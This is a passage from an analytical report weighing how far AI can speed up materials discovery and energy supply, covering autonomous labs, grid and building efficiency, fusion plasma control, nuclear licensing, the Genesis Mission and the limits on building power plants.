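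Better selection could reduce this waste. Eleven of the 34 targets met three conditions: they were clearly stable in one of the databases, a machine-learning model rated them unlikely to be disordered, and they kept their shape when their atoms vibrated in simulation. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this rule after seeing the results, so it will probably work less well on new compounds. The rule is still encouraging for AI because scientists could apply it without new quantum calculations.

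### Automated laboratories in 2025 and 2026

AI models now do more of the planning in automated laboratories. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* describes ChemAgents, a system in which one language model assigns work to four others, including one that reads the literature and one that designs experiments. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, AutoLabs turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks its own plans for errors. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the system still needs expert supervision. A laboratory described in NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions without help. This task is narrower than finding a new crystal because the laboratory can directly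 measure whether one recipe works better than another.

AI also helps with the kind of analysis that went wrong in Berkeley. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to write code, run refinements and search the literature, but people chose the final crystal models and checked the results.

Investors are funding more ambitious laboratories, which shows that they expect results but not that the laboratories have produced any. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and A-Lab, co-founded Periodic Labs, which announced $300 million of funding in 2025 to build AI scientists and laboratories for them to run. Lila Sciences, another US company, is building automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials.

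Faster testing alone will not clear the backlog of predicted materials. One laboratory working at A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days would need about 314 years to try all 384,870 entries in GNoME's database. A hundred such laboratories could finish in just over three years, but they would spend much of that time on compounds that do not form or have no use.

Researchers measure the performance of AI-proposed materials less often than they synthesize them. They did both with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates structures with a requested property. Its developers requested a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the suggestions, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals. The experiment was a useful test of the model, but the sample was disordered, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had already made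 the disordered compound in 1971. GNoME, A-Lab and this MatterGen experiment all stopped well short of a pilot production line.

### How lithium iron phosphate became a battery

Much of the work on a material can come after the compound is known, as it did with lithium iron phosphate, now one of the main materials in electric-car batteries. It occurs in nature as the mineral triphylite, which mineralogists described in the 1830s. In 1997 John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reported that it could store and release lithium in a battery. A system that searched only for new crystals would have missed it. Cheetham and Seshadri write that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds chemists already knew.

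The material was attractive because iron is cheap and the compound resists overheating. But it conducts electricity poorly, and the first electrodes could use only about 60% of their lithium, even at low power. Over the next few years, researchers made the particles smaller and coated them with carbon. These changes made the material a practical electrode while leaving the crystal almost the same. A prediction of the crystal's stability would not have shown that they were necessary.

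Companies then had to make the powder consistently in large amounts. A laboratory can test the powder with a few grams, but a single car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery needs more than 100 kilograms. Small variations in particle size, moisture or coating can ruin a batch, and engineers often find these problems only when they build larger equipment.

Testing adds more time. If a cell takes two hours to charge and two to discharge, it completes six cycles a day, and a test of 3,000 cycles lasts 500 days. Engineers can test many cells at once, but each still needs the full time. Faster charging may wear the cell out in a different way, and some ageing happens over time regardless of use. AI can estimate a cell's life from its first few hundred cycles, but for a new material somebody must run the full test at least once to check the estimate.

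Lithium iron phosphate batteries reached cordless power tools in the mid-2000s and a mass-produced plug-in car in 2008. By 2024, 27 years after Goodenough's paper, they supplied nearly half of the world's electric-car battery capacity. AI might well have found the carbon coating sooner, but it would have had less effect on the later years, when companies were building factories, lowering costs and persuading carmakers to switch.

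## What AI has contributed to energy technology

The claim that AI will make energy cheap and plentiful covers several mechanisms. AI can help people waste less energy, carry more power over existing lines, license new plants sooner or develop new sources such as fusion. Engineers have measured some of the savings in working buildings and grids, and most of those measured are modest. Fusion could eventually matter much more, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity.

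### How much energy existing AI could save

The main worldwide estimates come from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. *Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2025) models a "widespread adoption" case, in which companies and households everywhere adopt existing AI applications. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts the possible energy saving at 13.5 exajoules (EJ) in 2035. The world now uses about 450 EJ a year, so the saving is about 3% of current use, or 0.3% for each year of the coming decade.

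The table adds two narrower figures from the 2025 report. The freight figure comes from *Energy and AI*, Altiorem's summary of that report, and the buildings figure comes from the trade magazine Energy Digital.

| Use | Possible yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Industry | 8 EJ |
| Road freight | over 1.5 EJ |
| Heating, cooling and ventilation of buildings | 300 terawatt-hours of electricity (1.1 EJ) |
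| All uses, including others | 13.5 EJ |

Most of the saving would come from industry. A steelmaker, for example, can use AI to predict the temperature inside a blast furnace and burn less fuel. Spencer and colleagues estimate that such tools could cut energy costs by 3 to 10% in industries that use a lot of energy. If energy makes up 30% of the cost of making a product, a 5% cut in the energy bill lowers that cost by 1.5%.

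These figures describe possible savings, not savings that the agency expects or that anyone has achieved so far. PC Gamer's *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years* quotes the 2025 report's statement that there was "currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption. A year later, Spencer and colleagues wrote that most successes were still individual cases. Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier. A lack of suitable equipment is another barrier, since only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10 to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters that could supply data to an AI system.

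Like Acemoglu's estimate, this one holds AI's abilities fixed, so it leaves out anything AI might invent. But even several times this saving would be far smaller than the doubling of electricity supply that Binder forecasts, because his forecast concerns building more power stations.

AI may also raise energy use. The IEA warns that self-driving cars could draw people away from public transport. Spencer and colleagues estimate that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, about as much as the savings from AI would lower it. The electricity used by data centres adds to this demand. AI could therefore make many processes more efficient without reducing total energy use.

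### Forecasting and running the grid

Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment. If they cannot predict the wind, they have to keep other power stations ready to fill the gap. AI can improve the forecast by learning how past weather affected a particular wind farm. Spencer and colleagues describe a model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than the previous industry standard. A 15% improvement would reduce a typical forecast error of 100 megawatts (MW) to about 85 MW. Operators could then keep less backup ready, but the turbines would produce more power only if operators had been switching them off.

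Google DeepMind reported in 2019 that AI forecasts had raised the value of electricity from 700 MW of Google's US wind farms by roughly 20%. Its system predicted output 36 hours ahead and used the predictions to promise deliveries to the grid a day in advance. The company compared this with making no promises, so the result shows that promising deliveries adds value but doesn't show that AI forecasts were better than ordinary ones.

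AI can also adjust electricity demand. In eight European countries, software controls heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can reduce demand by 2,000 MW when the grid is short of power, according to Spencer and colleagues. This is about the output of two large nuclear reactors, but the reduction lasts only for short periods. Other systems monitor equipment for early signs of failure. One US supplier claims that its software monitors more than 10,000 transformers and has significantly reduced outages.

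### More capacity from existing lines

A power line's capacity depends on how hot it gets. Current heats the wire, which sags if it becomes too warm, while wind and cool air remove the heat. Ignoring sunlight, the balance is:

current² × resistance = heat lost to the air

The safe current is therefore proportional to the square root of the heat the air removes. If a breeze removes 44% more heat, the line can carry 20% more current (1.2² = 1.44). Operators have traditionally used a fixed limit based on a hot day with little wind. Dynamic line rating instead adjusts the limit to the weather.

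The Texas utility Oncor tested the method before the recent advances in AI. On average, its lines could carry about 6 to 14% more than under limits that already allowed for air temperature. The comparison is fair because both limits applied to the same lines at the same time. But the extra capacity came from sensors and well-known physics. AI mainly adds better forecasts of the wind along each line, which operators need to plan hours ahead.

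The agency estimated in 2025 that sensors and AI could free up to 175,000 MW of transmission capacity worldwide without new lines. The added capacity could help a great deal where a congested line keeps cheap power from reaching a city, but not where there is too little power to send.

Utilities may also have little reason to adopt the technology. In many places, regulators let a utility earn a fixed return on what it invests. If the return is 10%, a $100 million line earns the utility $10 million a year, while a $5 million sensor system that provides the same capacity earns $500,000. Regulators would have to change this incentive, since better AI would not affect it.

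Software can also speed up the studies that show whether the grid can accept a new power station. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central US, tested a program called SUGAR on a study that had taken it nearly two years. The program repeated the work in about ten days and reached largely similar conclusions. AI accounts for only part of this speedup, because SUGAR relies heavily on automating conventional grid calculations. Developers whose studies finish early must still wait for equipment and construction.

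### Cooling data centres and other buildings

The best-known measured saving comes from Google's data centres. In 2016 DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how changes to pumps, fans and chillers would affect energy use. When operators followed the system's recommendations at one site, cooling energy fell by 40%, then rose again when they switched the system off. This on-off comparison gives much better evidence than comparing one year with another.

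The effect on the whole data centre was far smaller. DeepMind reported a 15% reduction in overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers. Google's overhead averaged about 12% of what its computers used. At a site with that overhead, total electricity use would fall from 112 to 110.2 units for every 100 the computers used, or by 1.6%.

Later savings in ordinary buildings were smaller. DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane tested a similar system at two sites and reported that it cut cooling energy use by about 9% and 13% compared with the normal controls. These savings are useful, and they are probably a better guide to a typical building than Google's 40%. But two sites are too few to predict the savings in millions of buildings, many of which have old equipment that no computer can control.

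### Using reinforcement learning to control a fusion plasma

Fusion is a more ambitious route to plentiful energy. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In a tokamak, magnets hold the fuel in a ring-shaped chamber at about 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles.

Stretching the plasma vertically improves performance but makes the plasma unstable. If it drifts upwards, magnetic forces push it further up, and it can hit the wall within a fraction of a second. Engineers have traditionally designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, which takes a lot of work for each new shape.

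In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published a different method, which they had tested on a tokamak called TCV. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries many actions and learns from a score:

- A simulator calculated how the plasma would respond to changes in the magnets.
- The network received simulated sensor readings and chose a voltage for each of 19 magnetic coils.
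- The network gained points when the plasma matched the desired shape, position and current, and lost points when it came close to the machine's limits.
- After training, the team ran the network on the real tokamak without further learning. It adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second.

The network produced several plasma shapes, including one with a D-shaped cross-section that faced the opposite way from usual. It also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. Conventional controllers could already produce most of the single-plasma shapes, so the main gain was in labour, because the team could produce a new shape by changing the target and retraining the network instead of designing a new set of controllers. TCV's plasmas last only a few seconds, and the machine was never meant to produce net energy.

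At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, a team led from Princeton used reinforcement learning for a different problem, avoiding tearing instabilities. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect in a way that lets heat escape. The plasma may then collapse, which physicists call a disruption. The team trained one network on past experiments to predict tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network learned to adjust the heating and the shape of the plasma to keep the predicted risk low and the pressure high.

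In results published in 2024, the controlled plasma remained stable, while an earlier one with fixed settings had disrupted. Comparing a few plasmas provides weak statistical evidence, but the method addresses an important problem because a disruption in a power plant could damage the walls and stop production.

### SPARC in late 2026

The US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) hopes to use such methods on SPARC, a tokamak it is building in Massachusetts. DeepMind and CFS announced a partnership in October 2025. They are using TORAX, DeepMind's fast plasma simulator, to test operating plans before the machine runs. They also want AI to find the settings that produce the most fusion power within safe limits, and to control how exhaust heat spreads over the walls.

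A controller that works in the TORAX simulator could fail on SPARC if TORAX models the machine's plasma inaccurately. If SPARC works as designed, fusion reactions will supply much of the plasma's heat, and no tokamak has operated for long in that state. The partners will need data from SPARC to find out whether the controller works there.

Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), said in POWER Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* that the company's SPARC fusion machine was about 80% complete at the end of July 2026. He had no new completion date. A news article quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026) says operations will start in 2027. In 2021, CFS was aiming for 2025. The company has raised $4 billion.

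SPARC's first goal is Q > 1, where

Q = fusion power / heating power delivered to the plasma

The National Ignition Facility in California is the only machine that has passed this mark, as Shankland (2026) notes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog. The facility uses lasers instead of magnets to hold the fuel.

A power plant needs a much higher Q. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and half the electricity used by its heating system reaches the plasma. Each megawatt of heating then requires 2 MW of electricity and produces Q MW of fusion power. The plant can also recover the megawatt it put in, so it generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) MW of electricity. At Q = 1 that is only 0.8 MW for every 2 MW used. The plant would need Q = 4 just to power its heating system, and more to run its pumps and cool its magnets. Passing Q = 1 would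 be a major scientific result, but SPARC will not generate electricity.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) plans to build a fusion power plant called ARC in Virginia. CFS expects it to produce 1,100 MW of fusion power and 400 MW of net electricity, starting in the early 2030s (*Commonwealth Fusion Systems Builds on Learnings from SPARC*, 2026). Running 90% of the time, ARC would supply about 3 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.01% of the world's current electricity use. Even if CFS meets its schedule, companies would have to build thousands of such plants before fusion could make energy plentiful.

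### What plasma control does not solve

**Materials.** Fast neutrons carry about 80% of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion. They pass through the magnetic field and knock atoms in the walls out of place, which can make metal brittle. AI may suggest tougher alloys, but engineers will still have to expose them to neutrons for a long time to see how they age. Some surface must also withstand the exhaust heat, though better control can spread it out.

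A plant producing 1,100 MW of fusion power continuously would burn about 60 kg of tritium a year. The world's civilian stock is about 25 to 30 kg, and half of any stock decays in 12.3 years. Plants will therefore have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Since some neutrons miss the lithium, the surrounding layer must also contain a material, such as lead or beryllium, that releases extra neutrons. Nobody has yet run such a system at power-plant scale.

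Even if AI controlled the plasma perfectly, fusion electricity could still be too expensive to sell. The start-up Hephaestus says superconducting magnets are the largest capital cost in fusion, though it has an interest in saying this because it is developing a rival magnet material. The company says AI helped it find new superconductors and that it will begin manufacturing in 2027. So far it has made the new superconductors only in the laboratory.

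ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, shows how long fusion hardware can take to build. The last of nine sections of its steel vessel arrived in October 2026 after 16 years in production, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Workers spent three years repairing the edges of sections so that they would fit together. ITER plans to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039, four years later than it planned in 2016. Better plasma control would have prevented little of this delay. SPARC is much smaller and is run by one company, so it should be faster to build, but it is also years behind its first schedule because of delays that arose before it had produced any plasma.

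### AI in nuclear licensing

Nuclear fission already works, and people who want more of it often blame slow licensing for holding it back. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy reported a test in which an AI tool turned a safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page draft licence application. The tool took one day to do work that usually takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Smith (2026) reports in *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* that the tool also listed information missing from the safety analysis.

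Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* reports that a specialist checked the draft and found that it met professional standards. But the draft was incomplete, the one day did not include the specialist's checking, and no second team prepared the same document by hand for comparison. The test shows that AI can save weeks of writing, but not that a company would get its licence sooner.

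The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, says its reviews have become faster. Basia Sall, one of its AI officials, credits AI, and the saving is months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. However, the commission is also changing its procedures. A 2025 presidential order told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a wider rewrite of its rules under an order to encourage nuclear power. Reviews could be shorter because of AI, the deadline or a decision to ask fewer questions. To separate these causes, the commission would have to compare similar applications that its staff reviewed with and without AI under the same rules.

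Even a large cut in licensing time has a limited effect on the length of the whole project. Suppose review takes 18 months and construction takes five years. If AI halved the review time, the reactor would open after 5.75 years instead of 6.5, about 12% sooner. The gain would be larger if AI also helped avoid design errors that delay construction, but the licensing test did not measure that.

### The Genesis Mission

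The Department of Energy is trying to use AI across US science through the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion the US spends on research and development each year (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*). That would require productivity to rise by about 7% a year. The goal is ambitious, but much less so than Amodei's forecast that progress in biology will speed up at least fivefold.

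In its first year, the programme produced mostly plans and funding. It chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Together, these commitments are less than 1% of one year's US research spending. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work.

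Nuclear power is a major part of the programme. Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to speed up reactor construction using AI, will receive $60 million over three years, the largest single award as of July (World Nuclear News, *Prometheus project selected for federal support*, 2026). Microsoft has also committed $60 million to Genesis, including work on reactor control and licensing documents (Larson, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, 2026). In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 more projects, one of which will help CFS build a digital twin, a detailed computer model of its fusion machine.

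Gil has not published a measure of research productivity that could show whether the mission is on course. He told FedScoop that researchers still had to prepare many datasets before AI could use them, and that laboratories needed to upgrade their instruments. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which Gil disputes. If other scientists lost funding, a fair measure of the programme's benefits would subtract the work they could no longer do.

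Some projects have goals that are easier to check. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes a plan by Fermilab, a physics laboratory, to cut steps in chip design from months to minutes. Northeastern University hopes an automated assistant will save hundreds of hours of research time a year at a facility that produces rare isotopes. Researchers could test both claims within a few years by timing the same tasks with and without AI.

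## How fast power supply can be built

Binder measures the size of an automated economy by its electricity generation. Statisticians record this every year, so anyone can check whether growth is speeding up. Worldwide generation now grows by about 3% a year, compared with 19% in Binder's model once machines do all the work.

### Demand from AI and productivity from AI

News reports often confuse two effects of AI on power supply. AI companies want more electricity, so they pay for more power stations. AI might also make power stations cheaper or quicker to build. Only the second effect supports the claim that AI transforms energy, because a boom in any industry that uses a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelting, would also increase orders for turbines.

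Prices and waiting times help to distinguish extra demand, which raises both until manufacturers expand, from higher productivity, which lowers both. Both have risen for gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had 62 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW) on order or reserved in autumn 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). It now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that customers are paying 10 to 20% more for comparable new contracts than a year ago.

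Household bills are a less reliable guide to the cost of building power supply, because they can fall even when building gets no cheaper. Alabama Power plans to cut its rates by $160 million in 2027, or about $100 per customer, mainly because it expects more revenue from data centres. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the Texas advocacy group Life:Powered, explains that large customers help to pay for existing power lines and plants.

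Demand from data centres could still raise productivity indirectly, because manufacturers learn as they produce more. The effect is probably small for solar panels, since data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in electricity use. It could be larger for young industries such as battery storage. One data-centre operator has ordered a battery that will store four times as much energy as the previous largest, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

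### How fast supply and demand are growing

The table's national and world figures for electricity use come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The solar figure comes from the energy think tank Ember, as reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time at that rate |
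|---|---|---|
| US electricity use, 2026 forecast | about 2% | 35 years |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |
| Chinese electricity use, 2026 forecast | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| World solar generation, 2025 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, when they accounted for 1.7% of the world's 28,600 TWh. The IEA projects 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of 14% a year from 2025. Current use is uncertain. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* quotes an Energy Institute estimate of 788 TWh, which would make the share nearly 3%.

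Growth in world electricity use is speeding up slightly. The IEA expects growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* notes that forecast growth to 2030 also averages 3.6% a year, about 50% faster than in the previous decade. Data centres added about 70 TWh in 2025, only roughly 8% of the total increase. Industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles account for much of the rest.

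Solar power is the best evidence that people can build an energy source very quickly. It supplied 256 TWh in 2015 and 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to IFRF's *Solar surge halts rise in fossil generation*, so it doubled about every three years. China accounted for more than half of the increase in 2025 (336 of 636 TWh), according to Zawya's *Global solar capacity jumps 33%, China leads clean energy surge* (2026). Mass production and falling prices drove this growth, which began long before the recent advances in AI.

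Solar growth may already be slowing. The IEA expects solar to add about 600 TWh in 2026 and a similar amount in 2027. From a base of 2,778 TWh, that is growth of 22% and then 18%, which would lengthen the doubling time from 2.6 years to more than four. Panel supply is not the cause, because Chinese factories can make far more panels than the world installs. Grids have difficulty absorbing more midday power, and in Spain wholesale prices were negative during 17% of hours in the first half of 2026.

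China adds far more generating capacity each year than the US. In 2025 it added roughly 315 GW of solar, while the US added about 27 GW in large plants. China has recently added around 20 GW of gas a year, and the US a few gigawatts. Neither country adds much nuclear power. China usually completes a few reactors a year, and the US completed none in 2025. Chinese companies tend to finish a reactor in five or six years, while the two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took about ten years each. Much of that gap comes from differences in experience, supply chains and regulation, so the US could probably build much faster without AI.

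A gigawatt of capacity supplies different amounts of electricity, at different times, depending on the source. The world installed a record 647 GW of solar in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*, and solar output rose by about 1 TWh for each gigawatt installed. A gigawatt of gas turbines running 60% of the time would produce 5.3 TWh a year and could run at night.

In Texas, for example, Life:Powered's *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* calculates that capacity grew by 63 GW between 2021 and 2026, nearly all of it solar, batteries and wind. By the group's estimate, the output Texas can count on at the winter peak rose by only 9.3 GW. The group favours gas, coal and nuclear power, and the grid operator now counts on more than twice as much output from batteries as the group does. But even if the operator is right, batteries that last a few hours could not power a data centre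 through a long winter storm.

### The fastest growth on record

Whole countries have expanded their power supply much faster than the world is doing now.

| Country or model | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–1973 | 7.8% | 9 years |
| China, 2000–2010 | 12% | 6 years |
| China, 2002–2007 | 15% | 5 years |
| South Korea, 1960–1970 | 18% | 4 years |
| Binder's model, first doubling | 19% | 4 years |
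| Binder's model, second doubling | 41% | 2 years |

Binder's first doubling is therefore only slightly faster than what South Korea and China achieved with human workers. Both countries were catching up, using designs that others had already developed and drawing on millions of workers who were leaving farms. South Korea also started from less than 2 TWh a year, far less than one large nuclear reactor produces.

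The US generates about 4,400 TWh of electricity a year. To double that in four years, it would have to add an average of 1,100 TWh each year, more than the 849 TWh by which Ember estimates the whole world's electricity demand grew in 2025. If the US relied on solar alone, it would need to add about 1.7 times the world's record 2025 increase in solar generation every year. No country has come close to adding that much generation in a year, and none has doubled a large power system in two years.

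### What new power stations wait for

The table gives typical waits and the kind of AI that could shorten each. Software can plan, calculate and write, while robots could also do the physical work.

| What a project waits for | Typical wait | Could better software help? | Could capable robots help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | A little | Yes |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years | A little | Yes |
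| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | Yes, with the studies | Yes, with building lines |
| Permits | Months to several years | Yes, with the paperwork | No |
| Trained electricians | 4–5 years per apprentice | A little | Yes |

Turbine makers could produce more, but only by building more factories and finding suppliers for parts such as blades, which few foundries can cast. GE Vernova plans to reach 30 GW a year by 2030. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects the company to have 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which would leave it effectively sold out through 2032. Even though the investment company SoftBank has paid more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for a site in Ohio, most deliveries will not begin until 2028 and 2029.

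If all 30 GW went to the US and ran 60% of the time, they would produce about 158 TWh a year. That would raise US generation by 3.6%, far short of the 19% in Binder's model. GE Vernova has competitors, but they also supply other countries.

The turbine shortage is partly a result of manufacturers' caution. US companies completed more than 50 GW of gas plants in 2002, but demand then collapsed, and manufacturers later closed factories. They could expand faster if they were sure that orders would last. Strazik says he has not capped output at 30 GW, but also that the industry has never seen a market like this one. Smarter engineering software would do little to assure manufacturers that customers will still want turbines in 2035.

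Grid connections are slow partly because engineers have to check whether each new plant or customer would overload the network, and one change can force them to repeat the checks for others. Software such as SUGAR can already do these checks much faster, but somebody must still build the substation or line, often across land whose owners object.

Many of these waits overlap, so shortening one may save no time. Suppose a gas plant needs a turbine that takes five years to arrive, a transformer that takes three years and a permit that takes 18 months. If all three waits start together and installation then takes a year, the plant opens after six years. It would still open after six years if AI cut the permit wait to three months. Cutting the turbine wait from five years to two would save only two years, because the project would still have to wait three years for the transformer.

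Full automation, which Binder assumes, would remove more of these delays than better software would. Robots that could do any factory or building job would relieve the shortage of electricians and help manufacturers expand, but a county could still refuse a power line.

### How xAI built Colossus so quickly

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a closed appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The company says it had the first 100,000 AI chips running after 122 days. The local grid could supply only part of the power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. At one point the site had about 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of roughly 420 MW.

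xAI saved most of the time by using an existing building, renting turbines instead of waiting for new ones from a factory, and running them before it had an air-pollution permit. It argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit, but residents and environmental groups disagreed. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI placed turbines at a former power station across the state line in Mississippi.

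None of these shortcuts depended on AI, and they would be hard to repeat on a national scale. All 35 turbines running at full power all year would produce about 3.7 TWh. To double US generation in four years, companies would have to add about 300 such fleets every year, and the stock of idle rental turbines would run out almost at once.

The case shows how much AI companies will pay to avoid waiting. The IEA estimates that a gigawatt of advanced data centre capacity costs $40 billion to $50 billion, including the chips. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, a one-year delay costs them at least $4 billion. A 1.5 GW gas plant at $2,500 per kilowatt would cost $3.75 billion, so it could pay for itself by getting the data centre running a year earlier.

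Other developers are following xAI in planning their own gas plants. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines in case some fail, and the IEA finds that it must build 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. When turbines are scarce, one project's spares leave fewer for others. About a fifth of the planned US projects with their own gas plants had started clearing land or building. The agency expects such plants to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, though it doubts they will always be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

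### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to join the Texas grid and stopped new approvals until it was complete (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, suspended the approvals that data centres of 75 MW or more need to start drawing power. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

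By early December only the permit freeze had clearly ended. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but that by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) says ERCOT aims to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility regulator on 17 December. Another pause may follow. Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised a moratorium.

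Abbott was responding to a very long queue, which the table compares with what companies are building. The data centre estimates are from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, as quoted by Life:Powered. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) is the source for the peak demand record.

| Texas, 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| All requests by large customers, about 90% from data centres | 474 |
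| Requests that ERCOT provisionally put in its top tier | 66 |
| Data centres planned | 29 |
| Data centres under construction | 4.7 |
| Data centres operating | 3.4 |
| Highest demand ever on the Texas grid | 91 |

Data centres that exist or are under construction amount to less than 2% of the requests. Filing a request costs far less than building a data centre, and developers may file several for the same project. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility regulator, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". As a forecast of construction, the queue is therefore far too high.

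Binder argues that if one US state forbids automation, the work will move next door and the more permissive state will collect the profits. Texas had been one of the permissive states, but its government imposed the pause when data centres used only a few gigawatts. An industry that doubled every year or two would need far more land, water and power lines, so it would probably meet more resistance. However, the permit freeze lasted only eight weeks, and Kern reports that SpaceX apparently received the first permit after it ended, for a $24 billion project. Sites that make their own power and never connect to ERCOT may be exempt from the grid pause, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). Companies may therefore build more sites like Colossus.

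### Comparison with Binder's four-year doubling

At today's growth rate of 2% a year, US electricity use would take 35 years to double, compared with four years in Binder's model. Current growth does not support his forecast, since total supply is growing only a little faster than before even though AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. But it does not refute the forecast either, because his four years begin only when machines can do all the work.

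The historical record gives Binder stronger support. China doubled its power generation in five years with human workers, so a four-year doubling does not require implausible machines. But it would need a government as willing to build as China's was, and manufacturers that expand before they have firm orders. Binder assumes both in his model.

The number of permits needed matters more for growth than how long each one takes, because developers can apply years ahead, while factories are still making the equipment. In Binder's first doubling, the US would add about 1,100 TWh of yearly generation each year. In the second, which takes two years, it would add about 4,400 TWh each year, so officials would have to approve new plants and lines at four times the rate. AI could prepare and check the applications, but people living near the sites would have to accept the new plants and lines at the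 same pace.

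## What expert panels expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Amodei, Binder and their critics mostly argue from mechanisms and seldom say how likely their conclusions are. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research organisation, asks panels for dated numerical forecasts that it can later score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's monthly survey, LEAP. The panel began with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Rounds so far have covered science, robotics, the economy and AI research.

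### Electricity and new drugs

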